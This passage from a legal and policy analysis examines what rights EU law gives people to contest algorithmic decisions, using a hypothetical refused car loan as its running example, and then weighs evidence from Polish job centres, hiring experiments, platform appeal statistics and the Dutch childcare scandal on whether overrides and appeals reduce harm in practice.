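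The European Parliament and the Council kept registration but shortened the entries. Parliament presents this as a way to make compliance simpler and cheaper. Among the items they removed was a short summary of the provider's reasons, which had been in the 2023 compromise. Providers must still write their reasons down, so leaving the summary out of the register probably saves them little.

Machinery caused a larger dispute. One proposal would have moved all the product laws in Section A of Annex I, including those on medical devices, toys and lifts, to Section B, where the Act's high-risk duties do not apply directly. The Council of the EU's *Revised mandate for negotiations* (April 2026) reported that no national government supported this. It warned that the move would largely exempt these sectors from the high-risk rules for the foreseeable future and fragment the law.

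In the end, only machinery moved. KAN, a German body for workplace safety and technical standards, says in *Digital Omnibus on AI* that the change came at short notice and long remained contentious. According to AI Law Wiki's *EU AI Act Omnibus Deal May 2026* (2026), the German chancellor, Friedrich Merz, personally pushed for it, arguing that overlapping requirements would make European manufacturers uncompetitive.

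The Commission can still add health and safety requirements for high-risk AI under the Machinery Regulation, according to EEAS's *Artificial Intelligence*, a Council announcement on the website of the EU's diplomatic service. For a worker beside an industrial robot, being able to stop the machine matters most, because an appeal is of little use after an injury. The AI Act requires that people be able to stop high-risk systems, but how far this requirement will apply to AI in machinery now depends on the rules the Commission writes.

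Critics objected to the amendment for opposite reasons. MLex's *EU's simplified AI rulebook creates 'dangerous loopholes,' consumer group warns* reports that the consumer organisation BEUC, which had signed the 2023 statement against the exemption, said the amendment "creates dangerous loopholes". Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, considers the changes mostly cosmetic. She thinks the Act overregulates and demands too much of high-risk systems, and that the EU has only given itself more time.

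Both criticisms have some merit, because the amendment delayed the high-risk duties much more than it reduced them. If a ranking tool rejects a jobseeker in early 2027, she will lack protections that the original timetable would have given her. But a company that launches a new ranking tool in 2028 will face almost the same duties as under the original Act.

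## What rights to contest a decision does European law give?

European law gives people narrow rights to an explanation, a human review or a complaint, but no general right to contest an algorithmic decision. These rights are spread over several laws with different conditions, and most apply whether or not the AI Act classifies the system as high-risk.

A refused loan shows how they work together. Suppose that in December 2026 a woman asks her bank for €8,000 to buy a car. The bank gets her score from a credit agency, whose software calculates it from her payment history and other data. The score is low because the agency has confused her with someone with the same name who never paid a phone bill. A bank employee looks at the score and refuses the loan. The applicant doesn't know about the mistake.

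### Article 22 of the GDPR

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, has applied since 2018. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to certain automated decisions. The Court of Justice of the EU (CJEU) first ruled on the article's scope in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually known as the SCHUFA judgment, which sets out three conditions. There must be a decision, it must rest solely on automated processing, and it must have legal effects for the person or affect her in a similarly significant way. The GDPR's preamble gives the examples of an automatic refusal of an online credit application and online recruitment without any human intervention.

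Although Article 22 is worded as a right, the CJEU reads it as a prohibition in principle, which applies even if nobody invokes it. It therefore also protects people who never learn that software made a decision about them.

An organisation may still make such decisions if they are necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises them and provides safeguards, or if the person explicitly consents. The person must then be able to obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. These rights together amount to an appeal, but Article 22 does not specify how thorough the review must be, and the organisation can confirm its original decision.

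The loan applicant seems to fall outside Article 22 altogether, because a bank employee refused her loan.

### When a score counts as the decision

The SCHUFA case began in a similar way. A bank refused a loan to a woman known as OQ after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, sent it negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA to show her its data and delete entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its methods but kept the factors and their weights secret. It also argued that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

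The German court hearing the case found that banks almost always refuse a consumer's loan application when the score is low. The CJEU held that in these circumstances calculating the score is itself a decision under Article 22. Otherwise, people would lose protection because one company calculates the score and another decides on the loan. The agency would not have to explain the score because it had made no decision, and the bank could not explain it because it did not know how the agency had calculated it.

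The judgment makes such scoring unlawful unless one of the three exceptions applies. The German court had serious doubts about the national law that might have authorised it, because that law regulates how companies use scores and not how agencies produce them.

If the loan applicant's bank relies on scores as heavily as the banks in the SCHUFA case, she can ask a person at the credit agency to review her score, and can explain that the phone bill was not her own. But the agency can only correct the score, not grant the loan, and Article 22 does not clearly oblige the bank to reconsider her application if one of its employees made the final decision.

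### A human in name only

*CJEU's first ruling on Article 22 GDPR*, by the London barristers' chambers Cloisters, describes the word "solely" in Article 22 as a long-standing concern. A literal reading would let an organisation avoid the article by having an employee click "confirm". Europe's data protection authorities reject this reading in guidelines revised in 2018, which require meaningful oversight by someone with the authority and competence to change the decision.

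In the SCHUFA judgment, the CJEU considered how much the score determined the result, rather than how carefully the bank's employees thought about each case. Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* notes that human involvement at the banks made no difference because they followed the scores in almost all cases.

This approach is easier to apply because a court can count refusals but cannot easily tell what a clerk was thinking. It leaves doubt about less extreme cases. Verfassungsblog (2023) points out that the score counted as a decision because of a factual finding about how banks used it. A bank that refuses 98% of people with low scores is presumably covered, but one that refuses 60% may not be, and an applicant cannot work out the percentage from her own file.

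It is also unclear how far the judgment extends to software that an organisation runs itself. An employer might rank applicants with its own tool and have a recruiter approve the results. The CJEU was concerned about a gap that arises with three parties, and here there are only two. But the employer could just as easily claim that its recruiter made the decision and refuse to explain the ranking. Since the judgment defines "decision" broadly, a ranking can probably count as one if recruiters nearly always follow it.

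Article 22 no longer applies when a human exercises real judgement. This is reasonable for the ban, but the affected person also loses the right to contest the decision, even though the score may still have counted heavily against her. A bank that trains its staff to question scores could therefore have fewer obligations to its customers under Article 22 than a bank whose staff follow scores blindly. The AI Act's tiers avoid this result because adding a human does not lower a system's tier.

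### What an explanation must contain

If Article 22 covers the score, the applicant can also ask the credit agency for "meaningful information about the logic involved" under Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR. The CJEU explained what that phrase means in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025).

A mobile phone company refused a woman known as CK a contract costing €10 a month because the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet, using an automated assessment, had judged that she could not afford it. When she asked why, the agency told her that it had given certain social and demographic data equal weight. It also sent her information suggesting that her credit standing was very good.

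An expert appointed by the Austrian court thought CK should receive the data used, the mathematical formula, the value assigned to her for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. The expert also wanted the agency to list scores produced by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check this information.

The CJEU held that people have a right to a concise, intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles an organisation actually applied to their data, so that they can contest the decision effectively. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step meets this standard, but an organisation cannot refuse to explain a system because it is complicated. The explanation must let people understand which of their data the system used.

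For a credit score, it may be enough to explain how far different personal data would have changed the result. The agency could tell a loan applicant that her score would have been acceptable without the unpaid phone bill. If the bill was listed by mistake, she would see that immediately, whereas she might miss it if she were given a formula with 40 variables.

This kind of explanation is less useful for finding an unfair rule. If the agency told her that an extra €200 of monthly income would have been enough, she would know how to succeed next time. The agency would also have to tell her that the system had used her postcode, but perhaps not how much the postcode had counted against her. To show discrimination, she would probably need to compare her score with other people's, which is the comparison the Austrian court's expert had in mind.

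Agencies can no longer rely on a general exception for trade secrets. The CJEU held that EU law precludes an Austrian provision that, as a rule, denied access where it would compromise a trade secret. An agency that thinks an explanation would reveal a trade secret or another person's data must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests in each case.

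### The proposal to amend Article 22

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed changes to the GDPR, including Article 22, in a separate omnibus from the one that amended the AI Act. Data protection authorities have generally interpreted Article 22's contract exception narrowly, so that automation is not "necessary" if a less intrusive method would work. According to Arendt's *EU Commission unveils Digital Omnibus*, the proposal would relax this by permitting an automated decision that is necessary for a contract even if the organisation could have made it another way.

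EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights organisations, objected that the proposal would move Article 22 away from being a prohibition with limited exceptions. EDPB and EDPS (2026), the board of Europe's data protection authorities and the EU institutions' data protection supervisor, asked for clarification of the changes. According to Cuatrecasas' *EDPB and EDPS publish Joint Opinion on the Digital Omnibus Proposal*, they wanted to keep the prohibition as the CJEU had interpreted it.

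National governments first dropped the change from their draft, as EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus* reports, but a second draft restored part of it. According to an April note from the Council of the EU, *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), the second draft keeps the prohibition and its limited exceptions. But its preamble would clarify that automation can be necessary for a contract even when it is not the only way to reach the decision. This would make it easier for a bank to justify fully automated refusals, though refused applicants could still contest them.

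On 21 October, the Council of the EU announced an agreed position on the whole package (*Digital rulebook*, 2026). White reported the next day that negotiations between the institutions could begin once Parliament had settled its own position (*EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*). That may take some time, because two parliamentary committees share responsibility (European Parliament, *The Digital Omnibus Regulation Proposal*) and members have tabled more than 1,000 amendments, according to the campaign site GDPR-OMNIBUS (*Data Privacy Ranking*). Article 22 applies in its present form until the institutions adopt a change.

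### A wider right for borrowers

The loan applicant's best option is probably the 2023 Consumer Credit Directive, whose rules have applied since 20 November 2026. Article 18 covers any assessment of a consumer's creditworthiness that involves automated processing of personal data. The processing does not have to be the sole basis for the decision, so the article applies even though a bank employee refused the loan.

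The bank must tell her about the refusal without delay. It must also tell her that it used automated processing and that she can ask for a human assessment. She can then demand a clear explanation of the assessment, including its logic and its effect on the decision. She can also give her point of view and ask the bank to review both the assessment and the refusal. If the bank based the refusal on a credit database, it must tell her which database it consulted and the result of the search.

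These rights fill the remaining gap after the SCHUFA judgment. Article 22 might get the applicant a corrected score from the agency, but the directive lets her ask the bank to reconsider the loan. If she knows about the phone bill, she can show the bank that it belongs to someone else. Otherwise, the bank's explanation should at least lead her to the agency.

The directive does not entitle an applicant to a loan, and the bank reviews its own decision. It generally covers consumer loans of up to €100,000 and excludes mortgages, so someone refused a mortgage has to rely on other laws even though more is at stake. Because the directive works through national legislation, an applicant normally cannot invoke it directly against a private bank if the country has not yet adopted the necessary rules.

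### Explanation and complaint under the AI Act

The European Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act gave affected people no right to an explanation and no complaint procedure. Parliament pressed for both, and they became Article 86 (explanation) and Article 85 (complaints).

Under Article 86, a person affected by a decision can ask the deployer for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role in the decision and the decision's main elements. This applies when the deployer based the decision on the output of a high-risk system listed in Annex III, the decision has legal or similarly significant effects, and the person considers that it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights.

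Like the Consumer Credit Directive, Article 86 of the AI Act covers decisions that a human makes with the help of software. A jobseeker can therefore use it even if a recruiter carefully considered the software's ranking before rejecting her. But it entitles her only to an explanation. The deployer does not have to review the decision, and the Act does not let her demand a change.

Article 86 also excludes systems used in critical infrastructure and systems with an Article 6(3) exemption. EU or national law can restrict it further, and it applies only where other EU law does not already provide the same right.

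Software that assesses people's creditworthiness is on the Annex III list, unless its purpose is to detect financial fraud. But the rules for these systems apply only from 2 December 2027, so the applicant probably cannot rely on Article 86 yet.

Even in 2028, it may be unclear who owes a borrower the explanation when a credit agency runs the system and a bank takes the decision, because Article 86 applies to a deployer that takes the decision. A court could treat the bank as a deployer because it uses the output, or follow the SCHUFA judgment and treat the agency's score as a decision. If it did neither, neither company would owe the explanation under Article 86, and the AI Act would have the same gap that the CJEU closed in data protection law. The Consumer Credit Directive would still protect someone seeking a car loan, but Article 86 might matter more to someone refused a mortgage.

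Under Article 85, anyone with grounds to think someone has broken the Act can complain to a market surveillance authority. Complainants do not have to be affected by the system, so a charity or a competitor can complain. This right has applied since 2 August 2026 and is not limited to high-risk systems, although it is most useful where the Act imposes substantial duties.

The authority must take complaints into account in its work, but Article 85 does not require it to decide each complaint or reverse the decision behind it. If many borrowers complained about the same scoring system, the authority might investigate it, which would help future applicants more than those already refused a loan. For now, the loan applicant has little to complain about under the Act because the high-risk duties do not yet apply to her bank or the credit agency.

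### Posts and platform work

The EU has created fuller procedures for contesting decisions in two areas where companies make many automated decisions. The loan applicant can use neither, but both show that a right to contest can be much more specific than the one in Article 22.

Article 17 of the Digital Services Act usually requires a hosting service to give a user a specific statement of reasons when it removes their post, makes it less visible, stops payments or suspends their account because of illegal content or a breach of its terms. The statement includes the facts, the rule the user supposedly broke, any use of automation and the ways to challenge the decision.

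Under Article 20, online platforms must let users complain electronically and free of charge for at least six months after a decision. The right extends to people who reported content and disagree with the platform's response, such as someone who reported a defamatory post that the platform left online. Qualified staff must supervise the handling of complaints, and the platform cannot decide them by automated means alone. It must reverse its decision if the complaint provides sufficient grounds.

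Article 21 lets users take the dispute to a certified body outside the platform, free of charge or for a small fee. No other right considered here guarantees access to a specialised outside reviewer, but the platform does not have to accept the body's decision. Small companies are generally exempt from Articles 20 and 21, though not from the duty to give reasons. The three articles have applied to online services generally since February 2024, and they cover decisions by human moderators as well as software.

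The Platform Work Directive protects people who work through apps, such as couriers and drivers, whether they are employees or self-employed. It covers decisions that an automated system takes or supports. Under Article 11, a worker can ask for an explanation and discuss the decision with a contact person. If the platform suspends her account or refuses to pay her, it must give written reasons by the time the decision takes effect. She can also ask for a review, and the platform must give a substantiated written answer within two weeks.

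If the decision violated a worker's rights, the platform has to correct it promptly or, if that is no longer possible, compensate her. Only a human may decide to restrict, suspend or terminate an account. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. In countries that missed the deadline, workers may have to wait for new legislation before they can enforce these rights against a private platform.

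The time limits matter because a courier whose account is closed loses income every day, and a right to a review with no deadline may be of little use to her.

### The Council of Europe's AI convention

Unlike HUDERIA, the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence is a treaty. It opened for signature in September 2024 and enters into force about three months after five signatories, including at least three Council of Europe members, have ratified it. It binds only the countries and organisations that have ratified it.

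Article 14 requires parties to make effective remedies available for human rights violations that result from AI systems. People should receive enough information to contest decisions that a system made or substantially informed and, where appropriate, the use of the system itself. They should also be able to complain to an authority. Under Article 15, people also need effective procedural safeguards when a system significantly affects their human rights.

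The phrase "substantially informed" would cover a bank employee who follows a credit score. None of this depends on a risk tier. But the convention addresses governments, which can largely decide how to meet its requirements through their existing laws, and it gives them more freedom in how they apply it to private companies than to public bodies. The loan applicant could not use it on its own to demand a review from her bank. In a country that has ratified it, she might cite it to support a broad interpretation of national law.

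### Getting a right enforced

Suppose the bank confirms its refusal and the credit agency ignores the applicant's letters. Under the GDPR, she has a right to see her data and have errors corrected even if Article 22 does not apply, which may be the easiest way to remove the phone bill from her record. The agency normally has a month to answer, although it can extend this for complicated requests. She can also complain to the data protection authority, go to court and claim compensation for damage.

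A complaint under the GDPR gives the person complaining more control than one under Article 85 of the AI Act. The CJEU held in the SCHUFA case that a data protection authority's decision on a complaint is subject to full judicial review, so a court can examine whether the decision was right as well as whether the authority followed the correct procedure.

But the process can take years. OQ complained to the authority in the German state of Hesse in October 2018. The authority rejected her complaint in June 2020, and the CJEU gave its judgment in December 2023, which the German court then still had to apply. CK won a final judgment in Austria in October 2019, but Dun & Bradstreet gave her no further information, and the city authority responsible for enforcing the judgment considered that she already had enough. She was still in court when the CJEU ruled in February 2025, more than five years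 after she had won.

Both women's cases clarified the law for millions of other people, but neither woman got a loan or phone contract through her case when she needed one. Someone who needs a car loan this month will probably get more from asking the bank for a review than from a stronger right that takes years to enforce.

### What each right depends on

The rights differ mainly in which decisions they cover and how much automation they require. Only Article 86 depends directly on the AI Act's high-risk tier.

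| Right | What triggers it | What the person can obtain | Does the AI Act tier matter? | Use to the loan applicant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Degree of automation: a solely automated decision with significant effects | Human intervention and a chance to contest | No | Review of the score, if the bank relies on it strongly |
| GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | Degree of automation: the same kind of decision | An explanation of how the system used her data | No | An explanation from the agency, on the same condition |
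| Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18 | Sector: a credit assessment that involves automated processing | An explanation and a review by the lender | No | Review of the refusal itself |
| AI Act, Article 86 | Type of system and decision: a significant decision based on a high-risk Annex III system | An explanation | Yes | Probably none before December 2027 |
| AI Act, Article 85 | A suspected breach of the Act | A complaint, with no guaranteed decision on her case | Indirectly, because most duties fall on high-risk systems | Little at present |
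| Digital Services Act, Articles 17, 20 and 21 | Type of decision: restrictions on content or accounts, and for complaints also a refusal to act on a report | Reasons, an internal complaint and an outside review | No | None |
| Platform Work Directive, Article 11 | Sector: a decision about platform work that a system takes or supports | An explanation and a review, with written reasons for serious decisions | No | None |
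| Council of Europe convention, Articles 14 and 15 | Effect on human rights | Remedies that each party must provide | No | Indirect, in countries that have ratified it |

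## Does the chance to contest a decision reduce harm in practice?

Overrides and appeals correct some wrong decisions, but a formal power to contest decisions is weak evidence that contesting them prevents much harm. Staff may accept almost everything the software recommends, or often reject its recommendations without making the results fairer. People who appeal win surprisingly often, but many who receive a wrong decision never appeal, and some who win still get nothing.

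### Overrides in Poland's job centres

From 2014 to 2019, Polish job centres used software to sort unemployed people into three profiles, which determined what help they could apply for. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska describe in *Changing social citizenship through information technology* how the software combined eight facts already on file, such as age and disability, with answers that a clerk entered during an interview. It converted these into scores and recommended a profile. About a third of people ended up in the third profile, and most of them could get no support.

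Clerks could change the profile, so formally a human made every decision. According to ministry data from 2015, about half of the clerks had changed at least one profile, but together they had changed only 0.58% of all profiles.

Clerks seem to have left the profiles alone because doing so took no effort and attracted no attention, not because they trusted them. In an official evaluation cited in GISWatch's *Algorithms deciding the future of social rights* (2019), 44% of job-centre staff called the tool useless in their everyday work. But a clerk who changed a profile had to type a justification and saw a warning that the software recorded every change. Clerks also had little time, with an average of 234 unemployed people per clerk in 2014 and most interviews lasting four minutes or less in 2015.

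The figure of 0.58% understates the clerks' influence, because they could also steer the result through the answers they entered. The form had no box for homelessness, for example, so a clerk might tick "too much competition" or "health restrictions" instead. One strategy was to make sure a homeless person ended up in the third profile whatever the score. These hidden overrides could hurt the affected person, who could not see which answers the clerk had ticked and had no right to appeal against the profile. According to HIIG's *Profiling the unemployed* (2018), some clerks treated the computer as the final decision-maker, while others adjusted the profile to what the unemployed person wanted.

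*How Context Matters*, a later study of the same system, attributes the quality of oversight to policy, organisation, professionalism and technology, as well as to the mental limits of the people in charge. That fits the conditions in the job centres, where even a clerk with excellent judgement would have had only a few minutes to use it.

A collective challenge finally succeeded. The Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital rights organisation, campaigned against the profiles and persuaded the country's Human Rights Commissioner to take the matter to the Constitutional Court. The court ruled against the law in 2018, and the government dropped the system a year later. This helped people who had never complained, although by then the job centres had been using the profiles for about five years.

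### Frequent overrides that corrected little

An experiment by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre suggests that making it easier for staff to disagree with the software may not be enough. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues first had 528 people in Italy and Germany act as applicants. The applicants did sums for five minutes and, in a separate game, received money and chose how much of it to pay back. The researchers used the results to train software that predicted who would make a good employee or borrower. A "generic" version took account of gender and nationality, and favoured men and, less strongly, Germans. A "fair" version left both out.

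The researchers then asked 1,411 human resources and banking professionals to choose between two applicants, 12 times each. About a third worked without software, a third with the fair version and a third with the generic one. Their pay depended on how well an applicant they had chosen did at the sums or how much that applicant paid back. The researchers warned those with the generic version that relying on it could lead them to discriminate.

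The professionals often disagreed with the software. Even when it gave one applicant a much better grade, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. But they followed the generic, discriminatory version as readily as the fair one. Without software, they had somewhat favoured women. The fair version removed this preference, while the generic version turned it into discrimination against women and also made choices less favourable to Italians. The fair version did not reduce nationality bias, and the professionals' own preferences influenced their choices just as much with software as without it. In the centre's summary, EU Policy Lab (2025) concludes that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination.

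The experiment reduced each applicant to six characteristics, which may have put the professionals at a disadvantage. In follow-up interviews, some said their strength was assessing a person's particular situation, which they could not do in the experiment. They also wanted guidance on when to override a recommendation and feedback on whether their decisions had turned out well.

Overrides can add errors. Suppose software makes 100 yes-or-no recommendations and gets 20 of them wrong. A reviewer who rejects 45% of them at random corrects nine of the wrong ones but spoils 36 of the 80 right ones, which leaves 47 wrong decisions instead of 20. A reviewer reduces harm only if she is more likely to reject a wrong recommendation than a right one, and the number of overrides is not evidence that she is.

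### Closer reliance on biased advice

In a more recent experiment at the University of Washington, participants followed the software much more closely. HRD's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias* reports that they chose three of five candidates to interview in each of four rounds. Four of the five were equally well qualified, and their names and affiliations indicated their race. Participants had no recommendations in the first round, and neutral, moderately biased or severely biased ones in the others. The researchers simulated the AI to control how biased it was. There were 528 participants, according to OwnYourAI's *The Overreliance Trap*, and they followed biased recommendations up to 90% of the time. Norton (2026) gives the same percentage in *Recruiters Follow AI's Biased Hiring Recommendations 90% of the Time, Research Says*.

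Differences in study design probably explain part of the gap between 90% and 55%. When four candidates are equally good, following the software is an easy way to break the tie and doesn't lead to a weaker choice. In the European experiment, the applicants differed and the professionals had money at stake. The higher figure may apply more to close decisions than to hiring in general, but close decisions are also where discrimination is hardest for an applicant to prove. One intervention reduced the bias by only 13%.

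Some ways of working with software produce fairer results. NERDS, a research group at the IT University of Copenhagen, compared lists of candidates made by recruiters, by AI and by the two together. The recruiters' lists were fairer in terms of gender than the AI's, and more deliberation made them fairer still. The fairest lists came from recruiters who looked at the AI's suggestions and then searched for more candidates themselves. These recruiters could add people the software had left out, whereas the participants in the two experiments could only choose among the people on the screen. An applicant whom the software has wrongly ranked near the bottom may be considered only if a recruiter looks beyond the list.

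Staff in real agencies do not always follow the scores either. Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026), in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, analysed transcripts of caseworkers' discussions. The caseworkers paid attention to very high and very low scores but disregarded those in the middle. When they departed from a score, they argued that the algorithm gave too much weight to historical data and particular risk factors. That criticism is sensible, but a caseworker could make it of almost any score she disliked.

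### How many wrong decisions does an appeal repair?

Unlike an override, an appeal requires the affected person to get through several steps. A simple model multiplies the chances of getting through each one:

share of wrong decisions repaired = chance of noticing × chance of appealing × chance of winning

Here, the chance of appealing is the chance among people who have noticed that something is wrong, and the chance of winning is the chance among those who appeal. Suppose half of the people with a wrong decision notice, a tenth of those appeal, and 60% of those who appeal win. The share of wrong decisions repaired is then 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.03, or 3%. Out of 1,000 wrongly rejected job applicants, 500 notice, 50 appeal and 30 win. The employer can truthfully report that most justified appeals succeed, even though 970 people remain wrongly rejected.

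Improving the last step achieves little when so many people drop out earlier. If the employer's appeals panel never made a mistake, the share would rise only from 3% to 5%, whereas tripling the number of people who appeal, with no change to the panel, would raise it to 9%.

The model does not account for learning or delay. An employer that learns from one successful appeal may correct the fault for everyone, so appeals can prevent more harm than they repair. But an appeal that succeeds too late may repair nothing. The average also does not show differences between people. Those with the least time, money or knowledge of the system may be the least likely to appeal and the most badly hurt by the decision.

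### Appeals against online platforms

The most extensive figures on appeals come from the Digital Services Act, which lets users challenge moderation decisions both within the platform and before an outside body. The European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026) reports that users appealed 165 million decisions within the platforms in the Act's first two years, and that the platforms reversed 30% of them, or almost 50 million. The rate was similar for TikTok and Meta in the second half of 2024, when users challenged 16 million removals and succeeded in 35% of cases, according to PPC Land's *European Commission dismisses censorship claims around Digital Services Act*.

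Platforms restore posts on a huge scale after users complain. It probably helps that these users, unlike rejected jobseekers, can often see that a post has gone, can complain online for free, and can get the post back with little lasting damage.

Outside review has a more mixed record. Appeals Centre Europe is one of the bodies that settle disputes between users and platforms, including Facebook, Instagram and TikTok. It received more than 24,000 disputes between April 2025 and March 2026, about half of them eligible, according to its *Transparency Report* (2026). The results depended heavily on whether the platform supplied the disputed content.

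| What the user challenged | Eligible disputes | Decisions after reviewing the content | Platform overruled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspension of an account | More than 5,000 | Fewer than 150 | 35% |
| Removal of the user's content | About 2,000 | Nearly 600 | 52% |
| Failure to remove content the user had reported | Nearly 5,000 | More than 2,100 | 63% |

The centre overruled the platform in 59% of the cases it could review. But 72% of its decisions were default decisions, which it makes in the user's favour when the platform does not send the content. These count as wins even though nobody has examined whether the platform was right, and they frustrate many users. The decisions took 65 days on average, which is a long time for someone who earns a living from a suspended account.

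Platforms do not have to follow the decisions. The centre reviewed more than 1,000 disputes from three civil society organisations about content that platforms had left online, and overruled the platforms in 68% of them. It knows of only a handful of cases in which a platform then acted on the decision.

*State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement*, by Eder, Russo and colleagues, reports figures from another body, the Berlin-based User Rights, where two of them work. User Rights found the platform's decision unjustified in 84.4% of concluded proceedings. That includes many cases it decided for the user because the platform had not sent the necessary information. The figure was 72.1% where it carried out a full legal review. How often complainants got what they wanted varied much more, from 69% of the time at TikTok and 53% at LinkedIn to less than 7% at Meta's platforms. User Rights has an interest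 in presenting its work as worthwhile, which makes the low figure for Meta more convincing.

Where appeal decisions are not binding, the model therefore needs a fourth factor, the chance that the organisation carries them out. If organisations carried out only half of the decisions that people won, the share repaired in the illustration would fall from 3% to 1.5%.

### Why a reversal rate is not an error rate

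Platforms reverse 30% of the moderation decisions that users appeal, but this is not a reliable estimate of how often they get decisions wrong overall, because people do not appeal at random. Users who know they broke the rules are less likely to appeal than users who are sure they did not, so appealed decisions probably contain a larger share of errors than decisions as a whole. Appeals also leave out errors that nobody notices.

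Little can be learned from the rate, as an example with two hypothetical platforms shows. Each platform makes 10,000 decisions. On both, 5% of users who receive a wrong decision appeal, and 60% of those who appeal win. Nobody wins an appeal against a correct decision.

The first platform makes 500 wrong decisions. Of the users affected, 25 appeal and 15 win. Another 20 people appeal against correct decisions and lose. The platform therefore reverses 15 of the 45 decisions appealed, or a third.

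The second platform makes 2,000 wrong decisions, so 100 of the affected users appeal and 60 win. Another 80 people appeal against correct decisions and lose. The platform reverses 60 of the 180 appealed decisions, also a third, even though it makes four times as many mistakes as the first.

A low reversal rate is ambiguous, since the original decisions may be good or the reviewers may be reluctant to admit mistakes. Finding the error rate requires re-examining a random sample of all decisions, including those nobody appealed.

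### When an appeal applies the same harsh rule

Parents in the Dutch childcare benefits scandal had formal rights of appeal throughout, but the harm continued for years. The tax authority wrongly treated tens of thousands of them as fraudsters. It could demand back a whole year's benefit over a small mistake, such as a missing document or an unpaid part of the parent's own contribution, and many families fell deeply into debt.

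Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) reported that the Dutch tax authority used a risk model to help choose whom to investigate, and that the model treated the lack of Dutch nationality as a risk factor. Gaudeul and colleagues cite the report when describing the scandals that prompted their research. A civil servant reviewed the applications the model flagged but received no information about why the score was high. The civil servant's power to override the model was therefore only nominal, because it is hard to reject a suspicion without knowing what it is.

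Parents could file an objection with the tax authority and then go to court. But until October 2019 the Council of State, the highest court for such cases, accepted the authority's view that the law required full repayment, so a parent could lose even after proving that her mistake was trivial. The parliamentary inquiry's report, *Unprecedented Injustice* (2020), criticised the courts as well as the government and parliament, and the cabinet resigned in January 2021.

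The algorithm was only part of the problem, since the repayment rule would have been just as harsh if officials had picked the families by hand. Parents could hardly miss the repayment demands, and many appealed, but their chance of winning was low because the reviewers applied the same rule as the officials. More information about the algorithm might have exposed the discrimination earlier, but it would not have changed that rule.

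Poland's system for checking health insurance, e-WUŚ, has made thousands of mistakes because of outdated or inaccurate data, but it has a more effective safeguard. According to GISWatch, a patient listed as uninsured can sign a statement disagreeing with the result, see the doctor anyway and send proof of insurance within two weeks. Patients learn of a mistake at once and get treatment before the dispute is settled. But the procedure works badly for migrants without a national identity number and homeless people without documents.

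### What people need in order to contest

Some people never reach the first step of the model. An unemployed man in Poland told Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska that the clerk had simply started asking questions. He did not know that profiles existed, let alone which one he had.

People need help as well as information to contest a decision. For *Understanding Decision Subjects' Needs and Perceptions Towards Contestable AI Systems*, Yurrita Semperena (2025) interviewed people about a public system for detecting illegal holiday rentals. They needed officials to help them understand the decision and other people to support them in challenging it. She concludes that people's ability to contest depends on their dealings with officials and third parties as well as their own determination. This is a reason to fund advice centres and to let organisations act for people, as the civil society groups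 did in cases before Appeals Centre Europe.

In a separate study, explanations and appeal procedures made people regard decisions as fairer. Human oversight had no clear effect in that study, but human intervention improved perceptions of fairness in a later one. None of this shows that the decisions were more accurate. A polite and well-explained procedure might satisfy people while correcting almost nothing, so regulators should measure separately how much it puts right.

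### Should contestability lower a system's tier?

Krafft and colleagues argue that services customers can leave should be in a lower tier, because regulation should follow real exposure to harm. Cabral favours a lower tier for borderline systems with added safeguards. This would also give companies a commercial reason to design those safeguards well.

Critics have good evidence that the safeguards may be nominal. Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) reviews 41 policies that rely on human oversight. He argues that people are generally unable to do what these policies expect of them, and that the policies therefore lend legitimacy to flawed algorithms and let agencies and vendors avoid responsibility. A lower risk tier for systems with these safeguards would make this worse, because providers could then save money by adding a reviewer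 who approves everything. The European Commission avoids this problem in its draft guidelines by refusing to lower a system's tier just because a human makes the final decision.

One argument against counting appeals when setting a risk tier is that even a genuine appeals procedure can reach few people. If it repairs 3% of wrong decisions, the people subject to the system are almost as exposed as they would be without it. If regulation should follow real exposure, such a procedure gives little reason to lower the system's tier. Appeals also shift work to the people the system has harmed, who must discover the mistake, collect evidence and wait. Lowering the tier might mean less testing before the system goes into use, and so more mistakes for them to discover.

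In *The Right to Contest AI*, Margot Kaminski and Jennifer Urban (2021) defend a right to contest as a form of due process that should complement system-wide rules such as audits, not replace them. Their argument supports requiring contestability, but not lowering a system's risk tier because it offers appeals. The survey by Wang and colleagues suggests the same conclusion. If jobseekers value an appeal for reasons other than correcting errors, they have a claim to one even where it repairs little, but offering it does not make the system less dangerous.

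Supporters of a discount can reply that regulators should count contestability only where someone has shown that it works. Green similarly wants government agencies to produce evidence that a form of human oversight works before they rely on it. To test an override, a regulator could slip recommendations it knows to be wrong into a recruiter's normal workload, then count how many she catches and how many correct ones she rejects. To test an appeal procedure, it could re-examine a random sample of past decisions and measure what share of the wrong ones the procedure had corrected, and how quickly. To test an opt-out, it could check whether people who refuse the software get equally good service.

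This reply answers the objection about nominal reviewers, but it makes the discount much less attractive to companies. A new system has no record, so it would have to start in the higher tier and move down later. Reviewers who were attentive during a test may become less so afterwards, so the tests would have to continue. The provider or deployer would also need to keep logs and let outsiders examine decisions, which are among the more burdensome duties that companies would hope to escape by moving to a lower tier. A regulator could relax other duties but would have to keep those that produce the evidence.

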